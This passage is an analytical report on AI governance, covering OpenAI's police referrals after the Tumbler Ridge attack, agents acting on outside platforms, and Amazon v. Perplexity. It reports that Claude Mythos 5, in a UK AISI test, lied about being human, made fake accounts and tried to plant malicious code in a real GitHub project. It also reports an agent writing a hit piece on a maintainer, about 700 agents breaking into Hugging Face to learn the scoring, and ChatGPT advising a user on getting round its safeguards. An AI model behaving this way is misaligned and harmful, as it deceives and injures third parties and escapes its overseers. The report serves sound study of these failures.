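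The strongest objection to routine referral is that it could deter people who are not dangerous from talking about their violent thoughts. Someone frightened by such thoughts may tell a chatbot because it seems private, but may tell nobody if they expect a visit from the police. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument when it declines to refer cases of self-harm.

Users may not realise how much privacy they have already given up. When OpenAI explained that staff could read some conversations and pass them to the police, heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* treated it as a revelation. Before OpenAI decides whether to refer a case to the police, software has scanned the conversation and a person has read it. A decision not to refer can't restore that privacy, but it spares the user a police visit, which is much more intrusive than a reviewer reading the conversation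 and can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

The Tumbler Ridge case offers a little evidence that users who dislike a chatbot's safeguards may go elsewhere. In autumn 2025, after a series of cautious replies, the attacker wrote that she didn't like the new ChatGPT and would use another AI model. OpenAI says her use then fell by more than 90%. This is only one person's behaviour, and she was reacting to the answers, not the scanning. But a company that drives such users away can no longer monitor them.

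OpenAI offers some alternatives to contacting the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get a notice if software and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what the parents need to support the teenager's safety. In April the company also planned to let adults name a trusted contact, who would get a notice when the adult might need support. Both depend on someone setting them up beforehand, and a person planning to hurt others is unlikely to choose a contact who would intervene.

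### Rare threats and a missing number

In a search for something rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service has 500 million users, 50 of whom are preparing an attack. Software that catches 45 of them and wrongly flags one harmless user in 10,000 would give reviewers about 50,000 accounts to read. If the reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless accounts and missed none of the dangerous ones, they would report 45 dangerous people and about 500 harmless ones to the police. If a looser reporting rule led them to clear only 95% of the harmless accounts, they would report about 2,500 harmless people.

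Whether 500 mistaken reports are too many depends on what the police do with them. A phone call from an officer trained in mental health would be a small harm to accept for a chance to prevent 45 attacks. Sending armed officers to someone's door would do much more harm, and in some countries a report of violent political talk could put an innocent person in prison.

This arithmetic is a good argument against sending every flagged account to the police, but a much weaker one against referring an account that trained investigators have singled out after reading the conversations, as the lawsuits say they did in June 2025.

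Nobody outside OpenAI can replace the invented numbers with real ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day. The page doesn't say how many warnings about violence OpenAI sends to the police on its own initiative, although O'Leary's letter committed the company to being transparent about its reports to law enforcement.

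Reports of child abuse material are a poor guide to how referrals for violence would work. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they find, and a known abuse image is illegal whatever its owner intends. A description of a shooting is usually lawful, so a reviewer has to judge what the writer will do next.

The page also counts government requests for information. Emergency requests rose from 10 in the second half of 2025 to 28 in the first half of 2026, and requests for the content of conversations or other user material rose from 75 to 146. OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the 10 emergency requests in 2025. These figures don't measure how often OpenAI alerts authorities without being asked.

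To judge the looser criteria, outsiders would need to know how many accounts OpenAI's reviewers read, how many they referred to the police and how many of those the police considered a real danger. Only the police can supply the last figure, and they would have to report it to OpenAI or publish it.

Even a correct referral may not prevent an attack. If OpenAI had warned the RCMP in June 2025, officers would have had about eight months to act. But the attacker already had a history of mental health contacts with police, according to The Republic. A report from OpenAI might have changed how officers assessed her, or it might only have been added to her existing file.

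### The second account

A ban doesn't stop a dangerous user who can open another account, a problem Anthropic also has with hackers. OpenAI's software for detecting people who return after a ban for violence didn't catch this user. O’Leary says the company discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then shared the account with the police.

OpenAI says in its court defence that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures support its claim that the model often responded properly. But if many of the refusals came after the June ban, they also formed a clear pattern that should have sent the second account to a reviewer, even if nobody had connected it with the first.

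How ChatGPT responded to the attacker is also in dispute. The magazine Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on getting round its own safeguards, and the Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively.

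To detect returning users better, OpenAI would probably have to collect or compare more information about everyone, such as names, phone numbers and devices. Requiring proof of identity would make a second account harder to open, but it would also remove much of the anonymity that encourages people to ask a chatbot about things they are ashamed of. A less intrusive option would be to keep only the details needed to recognise people banned for violence, and to have a person check each match before closing another account.

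### Notice and appeal

OpenAI says it handles most enforcement directly with users, who are told they have broken a rule and can appeal. OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* page sets a target of ten business days for reviewing appeals and complaints, though complicated ones may take longer. A novelist banned over a violent chapter, for example, can appeal to get the account back.

The April post doesn't provide for a similar appeal against a referral, or say whether OpenAI tells people that it has reported them. Telling them in advance would be dangerous, because they might hide evidence or act sooner. That danger no longer justifies secrecy once the police have investigated and found no threat. OpenAI could then tell the user what it had disclosed and let them correct the record, unless the police had a specific reason to keep it secret. Without such a notice, someone OpenAI wrongly reports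 may first learn of it when officers arrive. Appealing to OpenAI then could restore the account, but it couldn't withdraw what the police had already received.

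## Agents acting on other people's platforms: a test that reached a real software project

OpenAI could read what the Tumbler Ridge attacker wrote but had to guess what she would do. When an outside agent acts on a platform, the platform sees a new account, a post or a piece of code. It doesn't see the prompt, the agent's instructions or the name of whoever started it, so it has to guess what is behind the action.

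In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several of them could break into computers. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and jointly develop code. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. The attempt failed. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

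### From a test network to a real project

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks to measure the models' full abilities. The agent therefore used a connection that the testers had given it, rather than breaking out of a sandbox.

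In some runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route. According to Anthropic, this made the task nearly impossible to complete within the rules (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first and failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, and wrongly guessed that the machine downloaded software from a particular project there.

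Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of what followed. The model got past GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account and submitted a malicious pull request. It then emailed the project's maintainers, posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of its code in an isolated environment and warned the maintainers. The model then created a second account to vouch for the change. When a reviewer objected, it called the problem an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious code back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The maintainers never accepted the change, and the model was still pressing them when it reached its token limit.

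AISI found out on 28 July only because its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic leaving a test system. Staff stopped the tests within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs, which covered seven models. In ten of them, they found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5's actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

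Some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour. The lack of harm shouldn't be very reassuring, because UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis based on replays. In a replay, researchers give a model the record of its task up to a chosen point and let it continue. Software simulates the tool results, so nothing the model does reaches the internet.

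Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points. The rate dropped to 13% when Anthropic rewrote the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model rarely stopped on its own. It did so in 2% of replays from the middle or late stages, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up. That may be right, but the early edit added a concern about harm and the late one added a fact about the developers, so these figures can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of the edit's content.

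AISI's researchers started their replays just before the model submitted the malicious change. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a summary to save space. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test or that the internet connection was real (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, even though it mostly answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a further section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples. Platforms may therefore be unable to stop an agent by telling it that it is bothering real people.

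Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", in which the wish to finish a task shapes the conclusions. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence either way. Every clearly invalid argument the team recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable.

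The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
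| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different causes. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might go further on a platform with fewer obstacles.

The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5 and began the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. AISI isn't sure, because the newer models more often suspected a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse on the real GitHub. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. It stated in 89% of runs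 that its tool results were fabricated, so it may have attacked more readily than it would attack real people.

Anthropic also says the safeguards on the publicly available Fable 5 would have flagged the attack immediately. GitHub can't rely on that, because it has no way to tell whether an agent using its platform is running with its developer's safeguards turned on.

### What the maintainers had to go on

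The maintainers had a pull request from a stranger, some emails and an endorsement from a second account. Only AISI had the agent's trajectory, which would have shown at once that both accounts belonged to the same agent. The maintainers had to judge the code itself, and that was enough, because the outside developer's test exposed the malicious code. Reviewing code this way works equally well whether a person or an agent wrote it, but it takes up volunteers' time, and an agent can write pull requests much faster than a volunteer can examine them.

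The clean-up went smoothly because AISI came forward and told GitHub what had happened. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions had broken its terms of service. The two organisations then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the model had contacted.

An earlier case, from February 2026, involved no malicious code, and nobody came forward at first. An account proposed a minor performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, in response to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request (Willison, 2026). He was following a policy that required human contribution, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

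The contributor was MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, and it responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for material to support a charge of hypocrisy. The post complained that Shambaugh had "decided that AI agents aren’t welcome contributors" (quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh calls the post an attempt to shame a maintainer into accepting the code.

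The agent's operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh and denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication. Outsiders can't check that denial without the agent's instructions. A malware scan would not have detected the harm, because it was in a blog post about a person and not in the code.

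In a second incident in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation was scored. Unlike AISI's agents, which had internet access by design, OpenAI's were meant to be cut off from the internet. Contribution rules can't stop a break-in, so Hugging Face had to rely on ordinary security.

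### Labels, signatures and limits

Platforms can require operators to label their agents' accounts and posts, so that each project can apply its own rule, such as the one on human contribution, without guessing. Willison noticed that MJ Rathbun's profile displayed crab and lobster emoji, which OpenClaw users favour, but few agents will be so easy to spot. A disclosure rule depends on honesty, and Mythos 5 lied about being human. If projects reject everything labelled, even well-meaning operators have a reason to leave the label off.

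Software that visits a website normally sends a short text, called a user-agent string, that names the program, but any other program can send the same text. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The agent's operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, defines a format for these signatures.

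A valid signature shows whose key signed the request and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It doesn't show what the user asked for or whether the agent is keeping to it. An unsigned request could come from a person or from an agent whose operator chose not to sign. Signatures therefore help a site admit known agents and trace complaints to the key's owner, but they don't help it detect agents that don't sign their requests.

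Maintainers can limit contributions without determining who is human. GitHub has long let them temporarily restrict comments and pull requests to established accounts or to people who have contributed before. Such a limit would probably have stopped the account that Mythos 5 had just opened. It would also have shut out the human beginners for whom projects label tasks as suitable for newcomers.

Checks that a user is human, such as sign-up puzzles or proof of identity, restrict who can get an account but not what the account does afterwards. Mythos 5 got past GitHub's sign-up checks during the real incident. A puzzle stopped the model's plan in one of AISI's simulated runs, but the simulation determined whether the puzzle would work. A person can also pass the check and hand the account to an agent. Stricter identity checks would make that riskier for the operator, but everyone else would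 lose anonymity.

Blocking works best against agents that identify themselves, for example by signing their requests, because a hidden agent can return under another name. Operators will therefore want some assurance of access before they agree to identify their agents, and Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows how hard such terms are to settle.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, includes an agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

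Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It complained that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling (Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

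Amazon argued that customers can't grant permission that only the site can give. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had accepted a version of this argument in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), about a company that kept using Facebook with users' consent after Facebook had told it to stop. The court compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can turn that person away despite the friend's consent.

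On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney followed that case and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a lawsuit is pending. Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal.

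The appeal depended on how the Assistant works. It takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating Amazon's site. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of the user and Perplexity. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to the lower court, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (Eric Goldman's blog, 2026).

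Perplexity clearly won, but on narrow grounds. The court found that Perplexity itself probably wasn't accessing Amazon's site, so its lack of permission didn't matter under these laws. The court didn't hold that a user's permission overrides a site's refusal. The finding applies better to an agent in the user's browser than to one that logs in from its maker's servers, and it hardly applies to Mythos 5, since no user had sent it to GitHub. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to admit the Assistant, so Amazon can still try to detect and block it.

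For ordinary shopping, users have a better case for using agents than sites have for blocking them. Someone who may press a button should generally be free to have software press it, and a site with a veto could block any tool that helped its customers ignore advertisements. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* records that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law. But sites also have legitimate interests. A site may have to deal with mistaken orders, and it can't investigate a pattern of errors if the agent responsible looks like any other customer. Those interests are a better reason to require agents to identify themselves than to ban them.

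### Who answers for the agent

Platform rules generally hold the person behind an account responsible for it. GitHub's terms of service have long allowed a "machine account" for automated work if a person sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for its actions. Under a rule like that, MJ Rathbun's operator is responsible for what the account did on GitHub, even if the operator never read the blog post. The rule is difficult to enforce against someone anonymous, who loses very little if the account is closed.

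Nobody had accepted responsibility for the accounts that Mythos 5 opened. AISI, which had started the agent, acted as the responsible party, but not because of GitHub's rules. If AISI had kept quiet, GitHub could have done little beyond closing the accounts.

Platform rules also don't usually apply to the company that made the model, unless it runs the agent. The Record notes that the July incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. A court may answer some of them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable.

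The Ninth Circuit's reasoning may give freedom to agents that work at a customer's request, but it may also make the customer responsible for what they do. If the user is the one visiting the site, the site has a good argument for holding the user to its terms. If a bookkeeper's agent orders 500 boxes of paper instead of 50, the bookkeeper should expect the supplier to bill the office, which would then have to raise the mistake with the agent's maker.
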